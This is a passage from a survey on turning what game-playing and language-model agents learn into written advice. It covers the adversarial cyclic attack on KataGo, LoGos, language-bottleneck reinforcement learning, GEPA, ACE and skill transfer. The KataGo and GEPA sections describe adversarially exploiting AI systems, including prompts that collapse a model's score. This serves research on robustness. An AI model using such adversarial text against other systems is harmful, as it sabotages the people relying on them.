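1. Build a small group and let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones join up in a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
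3. Close off its escape before KataGo notices the danger.

Meanwhile, the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned this plan by studying the adversary's games, then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not built. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used similar attacks to beat several leading programs.

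No other case so far comes this close to full transfer. Even top professionals normally cannot beat these programs, so a player without the plan would score close to zero. If we ignore the differences between the opponents, Pelrine's win rate of 93 per cent, compared with the adversary's 97, gives a recovered share of about 0.96. The adversary had not trained against Leela Zero and won only 6 per cent of its games against that program. Pelrine adapted the plan and beat Leela Zero at a superhuman setting, which would not have been possible by memorising the adversary's moves alone.

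However, Pelrine both worked out the plan and used it. The wins show that someone could extract the plan from game records, but not that a reader could win from the three sentences alone. To test that, researchers could give the sentences to strong players who had never seen the games, and give a control group general advice on playing against computers.

The plan is also advice about an opponent rather than about Go. It is almost useless against a person, because even a player with a few months' experience might see the threat and save the ring. It also does not explain why KataGo makes the mistake. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared its activations in pairs of positions where a single stone completed or broke the ring. The activations were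 similar until the 26th layer, where a few clearly diverged. The comparison shows where to look for a cause but does not identify it.

Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019 to analyse games and to play against. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. People could evidently learn a good deal from such programs without being able to predict how they would play against an unusual opponent.

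### Why examples did not repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to start a small fraction of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. Later versions defended well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it found a variant that worked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with newer versions and stronger defences. The results below are for cyclic attacks by adversaries trained against the defended versions:

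| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 512 | 81% |

A human expert could reproduce the attacks on the versions from December 2023 and May 2024. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program of professional strength with a vision transformer, to test whether the usual network design was to blame. Cyclic attacks beat that program too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter positions that expose its mistake.

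The successful attacks differ mainly in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person finds them all about equally easy to defend against, and can tell a novice in a few words what to watch for. KataGo can't take such advice and has to learn from examples, and what it learns from one shape doesn't reliably carry over to the next. So a short description of the weakness covers cases that extensive training missed.

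This makes the plan better evidence of understanding than Pelrine's results alone. Anyone who understood the weakness only as a list of winning positions would have expected the new training to fix it. But the description is still incomplete. One of the later adversaries won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version, at 512 search steps, with a trick that does not involve a ring. It led KataGo to give up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position prevented the recapture.

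### Language models that learn from KataGo

A language model can both play Go and write about it, so it could in principle turn a program's knowledge into advice. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) describes training a model to do this. The model first learns to predict how each move changes the board, then learns KataGo's evaluations of positions, and finally studies explanations taken from Go books. Because people wrote those explanations and KataGo supplied only the evaluations, the model might explain a move fluently without using anything it learned from KataGo.

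In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called LoGos on a much larger scale. KataGo analysed 10 million positions, and a template turned each analysis into text that sets out several moves with their likely continuations and names the best. The researchers added 100,000 human comments on Go positions and worked reasoning about mathematics and programming. In a second stage, the model reasoned in its own words and earned a larger reward the higher KataGo ranked its move.

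Their test counts a move as correct if KataGo lists it among its candidates for the position. On 1,000 positions, the larger of their two models scored 1.5 per cent before this training, between 60 and 70 per cent after the first stage, and 88.6 per cent after the second. The test is lenient, since even a version of KataGo that imitates beginners scores 67.4 per cent. A version that imitates top amateurs and professionals scores 87.8 per cent, and Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at about a professional level.

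The smaller model's score depended heavily on the form of the lessons. With the template, it reached 88 per cent. When the researchers instead showed it each position followed only by the best move, its score stayed below 50 per cent even after the second stage. Seeing the alternatives and their consequences apparently helped the model when it began to reason for itself. But the 10 million analysed positions are training data that no reader could take in as advice, so the result is closer to distillation.

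Strong amateur players then checked 226 of the model's answers, judging the move and the explanation separately:

| Explanation | Move correct | Move incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

In 97 of the 218 cases where the model chose a good move, its explanation was vague or wrong. Go has more than 600 technical terms, and the model sometimes misused them. It also wrote phrases such as "establishing strong positional influence", which are true of many opening moves and give a player little information. Ma and colleagues rewarded the model for its moves and its estimates of the winning chances, and nothing in the second stage penalised a bad explanation if the move was good. They did not test whether the explanations helped another player.

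## Agents that must put what they learn into words

LoGos could explain a good Go move badly without losing any reward. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the words part of the training. At intervals, a language model writes a rule that sums up what has worked for the agent so far, and the next round of training encourages the agent to follow that rule. Training therefore produces written advice that researchers can give to a person.

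### From good and bad episodes to a rule

The method repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays several episodes, which are complete attempts at the task.
2. A language model receives the episodes with the highest and lowest rewards, and writes a rule for earning high rewards.
3. The agent trains further, with an adjustment that favours actions that fit the rule.

The low-reward episodes help the language model ignore habits that good and bad attempts share. In a task of describing bird pictures, a model that saw only the best examples wrote a rule to include the bird's actions to make the description vivid. This led to captions about mating displays, which had nothing to do with the score.

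For the simpler agents, the third step changes Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table of *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected reward used in VIPER's weights. After each action, the agent updates the table:

*Q*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) ← *r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + *γ* *Q*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*+1</sub>),

where *a*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the action *a* that maximises

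*Q*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *a*) + *λ* log *π*<sub>*L*</sub>(*a* | *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>).

- *s*<sub>*t*</sub> and *a*<sub>*t*</sub> are the current state and action, and *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the state that follows.
- *r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the reward for the action.
- *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- *L* is the written rule, and *π*<sub>*L*</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a language model picks action *a* in state *s* when told to follow *L*.
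- *λ* sets how strongly the rule counts. If it is 0, this is ordinary Q-learning.

The adjustment comes from *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023), where a person writes the instruction before training. The formula above follows Hu and Sadigh in using the next state in the rule's term, because the agent is choosing an action for that state. Srivastava and colleagues print the current state there instead.

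Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent in a maze has just moved onto a red cell, and the rule is "On red, go south." With *λ* = 0.25 and natural logarithms, the sums are:

| Next action | *Q* | Probability under the rule | *λ* log *π*<sub>*L*</sub> | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.18 |
| South | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.09 | 0.21 |
| North | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.48 |
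| West | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.48 |

Ordinary Q-learning would pick east, but the rule changes the choice to south. If *γ* is 0.9 and the move onto the red cell earned no reward, that move is now worth 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 instead of 0.36. The rule affects which value the agent uses but adds nothing to that value. In Hu and Sadigh's version, the agent also uses these totals to choose its moves during training, so it will try south more often and learn whether doing so leads to more reward. Experience can still override the rule, because the agent would go east again if east's value exceeded south's by more than 0.49. On a white cell, the rule gives every action the same probability, so the choice doesn't change.

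Srivastava and colleagues set *λ* to 0.25 in one game. In their mazes, it switched between 0 and 1 from step to step. The reward for solving a maze was 1 divided by the number of steps, so whenever *λ* was 1, a clear rule would have outweighed any value in the table.

### Five tasks

The simplest task is a game for two agents. A speaker sees which two of five balls are blue and can only send numbers to a listener, who picks the balls. Any code works if both agents use it, and agents trained by ordinary Q-learning settle on arbitrary ones. People prefer the obvious code, in which "3" means ball 3. With the language bottleneck, an early rule was for the listener to choose ball 4 after hearing 2, 3, 4 or 5. A later rule was to choose the number it had heard. After 6,000 episodes, the listener's policy was 97 per cent similar to the obvious code.

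The researchers tested whether the language model could describe a code other than the obvious one by fixing the speaker to a scrambled code. The rules eventually listed the scrambled pairs one by one, and the listener learned faster than one trained with the instruction to pick the same number as its partner.

In the mazes, red marked cells where the best move was south, and blue marked cells where it was north and then east. The rules did not speed up learning in the first maze. When the agents moved to a new maze with the same colour code, those with rules learned faster than ordinary Q-learning agents, which could not perceive colour. They also outperformed agents that could perceive colour but learned without rules. All the final rules included the meaning of red, and 60 per cent included the meaning of blue.

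In two tasks the agent was a language model, so the researchers added the rule to its prompt. The agent described an image to a second program, which tried to recreate it. In one task the images were coloured shapes on a grid, and the rules came to recommend giving exact coordinates in a consistent format. In the other they were photographs of birds, and the reward measured how much closer the recreated image was to the target than to similar photographs that differed in colour, background or species. Descriptions written with the rules worked better than the original ones in both tasks.

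Srivastava and colleagues first published the method with these four tasks, and later added a robot arm that had to lift a heavy paper bag without tearing it. When asked where to grasp the bag, a model that can interpret images suggested the handles, which was a poor choice for such a heavy load. After comparing good and bad grasps, the same model wrote rules that favoured the middle or bottom. Over 20 runs, the robot with these rules reached higher rewards than one that started from the model's first suggestion or one that learned from images and rewards alone. It also adapted faster to a new bag in a new place.

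### Rules from mislabelled episodes

A rule might help for reasons unrelated to the agent's experience. The language model may already know something about the task, or any instruction might make the agent's behaviour more consistent. To check for this, Srivastava and colleagues also trained agents with rules based on false information about which episodes had gone well. In some tasks they presented high-reward episodes as low-reward ones, and in the mazes they shuffled the rewards. The same language model wrote these rules from the same kind of prompt.

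In the number game, agents with mislabelled rules had an average reward of 0.21 after 500 episodes, compared with 0.63 for agents with genuine rules. After 6,000 episodes the figures were 0.80 and 0.96. In the first maze, mislabelled rules slowed learning so much that the researchers left them out of the tests on new mazes. The bird task allows a fuller comparison:

| Property that the reward measured | No rule | Mislabelled rule | Rule from the best examples only | Rule from best and worst |
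|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.69 | 1.43 | 2.64 | 2.93 |
| Background | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.78 | 2.30 |
| Species | 1.59 | 1.21 | 2.51 | 2.69 |

The mislabelled rules are control advice. They have the same writer and format as the genuine rules, so the genuine rules must produce better results because of their information about what worked. Few of the experiments with human readers had a control this similar to the advice being tested.

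A rule based on swapped rewards isn't a neutral control, however, because it may recommend exactly what failed. For birds, the mislabelled rules were worse than no rule, so the genuine colour rule gained 1.50 points over them but 1.24 over no rule. As with policy summaries, a better control would be a rule that the same model writes without seeing any record of the agent's attempts. The robot experiment comes close to this, because the model suggested the handles before seeing any attempts. Its later advice to avoid them evidently came from the robot's experience.

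In the number game, even the mislabelled rules brought the listener closer to the obvious code than ordinary Q-learning did, so some of the improvement in clarity probably came from the language model's bias toward natural codes.

### Three studies with people

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method with people in three of the tasks. They state which differences were statistically significant but give the scores only in charts, so readers can't calculate an exact recovered share.

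In the maze study, 50 university students tried to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. They could see only the cells they had visited and the walls they had bumped into. One group had no help. Another saw a map of a different maze with the same colour code, with arrows showing the best move from every cell. A third received a randomly chosen rule that an agent had learned. The students given a rule needed significantly fewer steps than either of the other groups, and they rated their aid more useful than the map group rated theirs.

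The map group is close to the comparison Michie's criterion requires, because its members could study a complete policy and draw their own conclusions. Most of the arrows were useless in the new maze, and the students found it hard to pick out the ones that mattered. Students given the rules did not have to make that selection themselves. But no group received different advice as a control, and a sentence such as "The colours are clues" might have produced much of the same improvement.

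These rules were far from a complete strategy. When Llama 2, the language model that wrote them, had to solve mazes using only the final rules, it never reached the goal within the time allowed. Llama 2 is weak by current standards, and a newer model might have succeeded. The students could make up for what the rules left out, for example by remembering where the walls were.

In the grid study, 20 people recruited online each rebuilt five images from descriptions that a language model had written with a rule, and five from its original descriptions. They were significantly faster and more accurate with the rule-based descriptions, and 55 per cent preferred them. Most of the others preferred the originals because those left them more freedom. The participants never saw the rule, so the study shows that it improved the language model's writing but doesn't show whether people could apply it.

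In the bird study, 12 people wrote the descriptions themselves, and an image generator turned their text into pictures. Half received a rule, such as to describe the bird's colouring accurately. Their descriptions led to significantly better results for colour and species, but not for background. One person without a rule wrote, "A barbed wire is an uncomfortable stop for a bird." Someone with a rule described the same photograph by listing the colours of the chest, head, wings and beak. People mostly learn from the rule what the score depends on, so telling them that directly might have worked just as well.

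### Does the rule describe the agent?

The maze agent's table listed cells by position and contained nothing about colour, so "On red, go south" cannot be why the agent went south in the first round of training. The language model derived the rule from the record of the agent's moves, which included the colours. The rule is useful and predicts many good moves, but it does not accurately describe how that agent chose its moves.

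After the next round of training, the rule has influenced the table, so it is part of the reason for what the agent does. Any agreement between the rule and the agent's behaviour is therefore partly the result of changing the agent to fit the rule. The agent can also learn to ignore a bad rule, so the latest rule may not match its behaviour. A reader's improvement shows that the rule contains something useful about the task, but not that anyone understood the agent as it was before the rule changed it. Using this method to find out what KataGo has learned would produce a different Go program.

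Rules can also be vague or wrong. One rule for the bird task was to convey the mood of a scene, such as the serenity of a snowy day. Srivastava and colleagues warn that people might trust such rules too much where safety matters. They also argue that a mistake in the reward is easier to notice in a written rule than in a network, but this is only true if the rule describes the behaviour that the mistake encourages.

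Changing the agent may still be worthwhile. A task often has many equally good policies, and some are much easier to describe than others, so it makes little sense to train an obscure one and then struggle to explain it. Filan's Go challenge also allowed for changing the agent.

Hu and Sadigh provide the best evidence for this argument. They trained agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. One agent was trained with an instruction to treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card, and another with the same instruction for rank. Playing with copies of themselves, they averaged about 23.8 and 23.9 points out of 25, compared with 24.0 for an agent trained by ordinary Q-learning, so making the policy describable lowered the score very little.

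Ten people then played one game under each of these conditions:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

Teams that saw the instruction scored higher than teams that did not, closing about 68 per cent of the gap to the agents' own score. Without the instruction, people found the describable agents no easier to play with than the ordinary one.

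Hu and Sadigh did not give anyone a post-training description of the ordinary agent. Its mixture of colour and rank hints would be harder to summarise, but a good summary might have helped too. The experiment therefore shows that the right description helps people work with a describable agent, but not how much of the benefit came from training the agent to be describable. Such training may also weaken agents more in harder games. A Go program that had to stay close to short rules might no longer play the moves that people want to learn from it.

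Another way to connect the rule to the agent is to make every action depend on the rule. In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes several rules, a trained policy selects one, and the action follows from the selected rule. The rule is then a cause of the action, though the language model may still add information that isn't in the rule when applying it.

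*Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a language-model agent and updates a pool of written rules from the same episodes. If such an agent improves, we can credit the rules only if they also help a model whose weights have not changed. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, rules written by people helped such a model, but the rules that the system learned did not.

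### How much game knowledge people can pass on in words

Before Srivastava and colleagues asked machines to write rules, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, measured how well people could teach each other in this way. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, and then wrote a message for the next person in the chain, who read it before playing and could edit it before passing it on. Everyone's bonus depended partly on how well the next player did.

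The first players completed almost 20 levels in total across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more levels than the one before. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average person who learned alone with unlimited lives, after about the same total number of lives. The comparison is rough, because solo players restarted from the level they had reached, while each new member of a chain started from the beginning. Still, it suggests that little useful knowledge was lost when people wrote it down.

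Readers played best after messages with specific statements about how the game worked or what to do. General strategies were also associated with better play, but length itself did not help. These teachers had learned as people do and already had most of the same concepts as their readers. A superhuman agent's knowledge may be much harder to put into words.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, studied a strategy that a machine had found but people almost never did. The 1,155 participants chose paths through a network of gains and losses, where the best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger gains. Only one of the 600 people in groups without machines discovered it. In the other groups, people could watch and copy players from the previous generation, and the first generation included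 three machines. The strategy survived to the last generation in 9 of 15 groups.

The players passed on only demonstrations, but the researchers also asked them to describe their strategy in writing. In each later generation of the groups that had started with machines, about 30 to 50 per cent of players mentioned accepting losses. So people could learn the machine's discovery from examples, and many could then put it into words. Nobody tested whether the written descriptions alone could teach it to someone new.

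In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) had a machine write the advice for people, using games like those in the 2021 study. Their agent keeps 20 guesses about a game's rules, each written as a short program, and favours guesses that explain what it has seen. It plans its moves with the best guess, and a language model turns that guess into advice. Unlike the maze rules, the advice therefore describes beliefs the agent uses. But it mainly explains how the game works and leaves the player to work out how to win.

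The study had three groups of 40 people. The first learned from experience alone, the second also received a message from an earlier human player, and the third also received a message from the agent. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and combined how far people got with how quickly they learned. Human advice raised scores by 0.12 and the agent's advice by 0.15, a difference that was not significant. If the human messages count as control advice, this is evidence that the agent could teach about as well as a person, but not that it had anything extra to teach. Advice from either source helped little in games that depended on quick reactions.

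Colas and colleagues also ran chains of ten agents with two lives each. Scores rose over the generations in the eight games the first agents had not already mastered, but sometimes dropped in two of them. One of these two games had two good ways to survive, and a message that described only one could steer later agents away from the other.

About 11 per cent of the messages people wrote contained mistakes. In one game, a message wrongly warned that the green blocks were dangerous. The person and the agent who received it both avoided green blocks for their first three attempts, while other players touched them five times on average. By following the advice, they missed the experience that would have shown them the warning was wrong.

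## Written playbooks for language-model agents

In the mazes of Srivastava and colleagues, the agent learned in a table of values, and the written rules only influenced that table. An agent that is itself a language model can do all of its learning in text. Its developers leave the weights alone and give it a written guide to read before each task. The guide improves through a loop:

1. The agent attempts some tasks with the current guide.
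2. A language model reviews the successes and failures.
3. It revises the guide.
4. The agent tries again with the new version.

If the weights never change, everything the agent has learned since the loop began is in the guide, where anyone can read it. When training has changed the weights, as with AlphaZero and KataGo, any text about the agent's skill is a description written afterwards and may miss most of that skill. But a guide from the loop was written for a model that already knew a great deal, so another reader may get less from it.

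### Rewriting a prompt after its failures

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, apply the loop to prompts, the instructions that a language model receives with each task. Their method, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool of prompts and works as follows:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training tasks.
2. Record the model's reasoning, actions and score, along with any comments from the scoring program, such as error messages.
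3. Have a language model work out which instructions helped or hurt, and write a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same tasks. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on a separate set of validation tasks.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average on the validation tasks.

In the first step, GEPA chooses a prompt to revise from those that score highest on at least one validation task. It drops any that another prompt beats overall, and favours those that lead on the most tasks. A prompt that handles one unusual kind of task well can therefore be chosen, and its instructions carried into later prompts, even if its average is not the best. On four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the researchers always revised the prompt with the best average.

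One of the tasks is to answer a question that needs two searches. The original prompt for the second search was one line. The evolved prompt fills most of a page, and its main advice, which a person could also use, is to search for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

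Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that does change the weights. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several searches (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
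| Checking claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating work without revealing private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. Other researchers have trained with hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a longer GRPO run might have narrowed GEPA's lead. GEPA's written prompts compared least well in competition mathematics, where GRPO gained more than twice as much as GEPA.

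The researchers also ran GEPA in reverse, to look for prompts that lower performance. Adding trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. So a text can change a model's score a great deal without containing any knowledge of the task.

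### A playbook that grows by small additions

A model that repeatedly rewrites a guide can erase most of it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an agent scored 66.7 using a guide of 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) built up by an earlier method. At the next revision, the model shortened the guide to 122 tokens and the agent's score fell to 57.1, below the 63.7 it scored without a guide.

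Their own method, ACE, stores the guide, which they call a playbook, as a list of separate items and never rewrites the whole text. Each item has a count of how often the agent has found it helpful or harmful. One model attempts the tasks, a second draws lessons from the attempts, and a third turns the lessons into a few new or corrected items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes duplicates. The same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, is used for all three roles, so no stronger model can add its knowledge to the playbook.

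The main benchmark was AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. The average score was 42.4 without help, 46.0 when the model received as many worked examples from the training tasks as would fit, and 59.4 with the playbook. Comparing the playbook with the worked examples is close to the comparison in Michie's criterion, except that the reader is a machine.

The playbook's quality depends on the feedback the agent gets. In AppWorld, ACE scored 57.2 without seeing any correct answers, because the agent could tell whether its code ran. Labelling entries in financial documents gives no such signal. When ACE updated its playbook during that test without the answers, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent, because the playbook now included false lessons, like the warning about the green blocks.

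Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed guidance than with concise generalisations. They make exceptions for simple tasks such as HotpotQA, where a short instruction may be enough. A person may therefore be able to read each item in a detailed playbook even though the playbook as a whole falls outside the human window.

### Comparing attempts in words

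*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent, adapts GRPO to produce written lessons instead of weight changes. Suppose a model attempts a problem five times and is right twice. GRPO subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.22 for each right answer and −0.82 for each wrong one. These numbers determine how the weights change. In the training-free version, the model summarises the five attempts, explains why some succeeded, and writes a short lesson. It then adds the lesson to a library, uses it to correct or delete an older one, or leaves the library as it is.

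The team used 100 practice problems and went through them three times. The results below are for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with a tool for running code, averaged over 32 runs of each competition:

| Lessons the model received | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Written directly, without the learning process | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| Learned without the correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
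| Learned from one attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Learned by the full method | 82.7 | 73.3 |

The directly written lessons are a good control because they had the same author as the full method's lessons and there were just as many of them. They did not help at all, so the full method's gain came from experience with the problems, not from having a page of sensible advice about mathematics.

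The team also concludes that text can replace expensive training, because its lessons cost about $18 and weight training that cost $10,000 or more produced models with lower scores. But those models were smaller and had much lower scores before training. One weight-training method raised Qwen2.5-32B from 29.6 to 67.0 on AIME 2024, while written lessons raised Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size, from 29.1 to only 33.5. On a set of web-search tasks, lessons lowered the first-attempt success rate of another 32-billion-weight model from 27.5 to 25.5 per cent. Most of what the weight-trained models gained from long practice in mathematics was missing from the written lessons.

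Combining written text with training can also work better than either alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, had a small model write a short judgement of its progress before every action. On simulated household tasks, this raised its success rate from 20.3 to 58.6 per cent. Training with GRPO alone reached 86.7 per cent, and GRPO with the judgements, which were also used as part of the reward, reached 96.9. Much of the learning was in the weights, and the judgements assessed the model's progress rather than recording what it had learned.

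### Giving the guide to another model

In GEPA, ACE and the Tencent method, the learning took place in the text, so a second model can receive all of it. Agrawal and colleagues gave prompts that Qwen3-8B had evolved for itself to GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company:

| Task | Gain with its own evolved prompt | Gain with Qwen3-8B's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| HoVer | 5.3 | 8.3 |
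| PUPA | 15.9 | 11.5 |
| IFBench | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| Average | 12.2 | 9.0 |

Most of the gain in searching carried over from Qwen3-8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, but most of the gain in mathematics did not. How to run a second search depends largely on the task, so the same advice applies to any model. Advice on mathematics may have more to do with correcting one model's habits. The share of the performance gap recovered is not a useful measure here, because Qwen3-8B with its own prompts scored only 1.8 points above GPT-4.1 Mini without them, and GPT-4.1 Mini easily overtook it once given those prompts.

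More recent experiments use skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. *SkillRevise* (2026) gave four models the skills that GPT-5.5 had produced for 57 tasks it had solved:

| Reader | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Skill revised for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 28% | 58% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25% | 47% | 67% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 28% | 33% | 58% |
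| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 11% | 19% | 46% |

The tasks were selected so that GPT-5.5 succeeds on all of them, and its skills closed between 7 and 41 per cent of the gap between the readers' success rates and 100 per cent. The study attributes the differences between readers to how well each one followed GPT-5.5's conventions for using tools and checking results. Every reader did better with a skill revised for it.

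Other results range from nearly complete transfer to harm. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 raised six other models' pass rates by about 35 to 44 percentage points. GPT-5.2 passed 65.0 per cent of the tests with these skills and 69.8 per cent with skills it wrote itself. *OpenSkill* (2026) had the same model produce skills by three methods and gave them to four weaker models. Skills from two methods helped the weaker models, but skills from the third made them perform worse than they did with no skill, so a capable writer does not guarantee useful skills.

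*SkillGen* (2026) tested 120 combinations of writer, reader and task. The written skill raised the score by more than 5 points in 42 per cent of them and lowered it in 30 per cent. In some of the remaining cases, the score did not change because the system had rejected the skill and passed on an empty one. The strongest agents did not write the most useful skills. On household tasks, those came from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small and old model.

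*WikiSkill* (2026) proposes an explanation that fits these results, that general procedures carry over while workarounds for one model's weaknesses can harm another. As an invented example, "Check the file before you submit it" should help most readers, while "Take at least ten steps" might correct a model that stops too early but waste another's time. The kitchen tips also depended on players' existing mistakes.

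Some gains disappear almost entirely when a different model uses the skill. In *SKILL.PNG* (2026), a text skill optimised for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, raised three other models' scores by 1.9 to 5.9 points on a question-answering benchmark, but did not significantly raise them on any other benchmark.

### Describing what the weights already do

A text can also describe an ability that a model already has. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) studied small models that can either answer immediately or reason first. They collected the programming problems on which reasoning changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. A larger model explained each change, and another condensed the explanations into a short prompt for the small models to use without reasoning. For predicting program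 errors, the advice was to trace the program on the actual values and report the first failure, without silently repairing bad input.

Faisal and colleagues report that the method works on many small models, and that a prompt sometimes also helps models other than the one it came from. In one test example, a program compares an empty piece of text with zero, which causes an error. The model missed the error without the prompt but predicted it with the prompt. Its answer with the prompt took 246 tokens, compared with 312 when it reached the same answer by reasoning. These prompts describe what reasoning does for a particular model, so they can omit anything the larger model missed.

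*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) measures such an omission more directly. The researchers trained a soft prompt, a set of numbers given to a model in place of words, to help the model find objects in pictures. The model then described the soft prompt in plain language. When the researchers tried both on a newer model, the soft prompt worked better than the description on 18 of 20 datasets, by 2.3 points on average. The description had left out part of what training had put into the soft prompt, even though the model that wrote it had used the soft prompt itself.

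### Training guidance into the weights

The reverse step starts with written guidance and ends with a model that no longer needs to read it. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, begin with two copies of the same model. The teacher copy receives the guidance and stays fixed. The student copy does not receive it, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. In symbols, training reduces the difference between

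*π*<sub>*T*</sub>(next token | *h*, *u*, *g*) and *π*<sub>*S*</sub>(next token | *h*, *u*),

where *h* is the history of the task, *u* is the part of the current action written so far, and *g* is the guidance. Because the copies start out identical, the student can only be learning the effect of *g*.

The researchers drafted some of the guidance from failed attempts, and language models refined it by comparing failures with successes. The guidance for a household task includes a warning that putting an object in the right place is not enough if the object must be heated first.

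They also varied who produced the history and who began the current action. Success rates for Qwen3-8B, working without the guidance, were:

| Training | ToolQA (looking up data) | OfficeBench (office work) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 7.0 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Teacher's history, teacher's action | 81.7 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Student's history, teacher's action | 81.1 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
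| Teacher's history, student's action | 79.8 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Student's history, student's action | 74.5 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 58.9 |

The best design overall, in which the history comes from the student and the action from the teacher, resembles DAgger. If the student has also begun the action badly, the teacher often cannot finish it sensibly.

In this experiment the guidance existed as text first, and training then copied its effect into the student's weights. The guidance therefore shows much of what the student was taught, though not exactly how the teacher copy applied it. Such students could help test explanations of networks. One team could train a student on secret guidance, and another could try to recover the guidance from the student alone.

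### An adviser who is taken away

In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) let a small student model ask a stronger model for help in its own words while working on a task. When the student asks for help and succeeds, the system stores the transcript. The student later attempts the same task alone, and a copy of the student that can see the transcript assigns a probability to each token the student writes. Training makes a token more likely if the copy gave it a higher probability than the student did. The student also learns from the ordinary reward for completing tasks.

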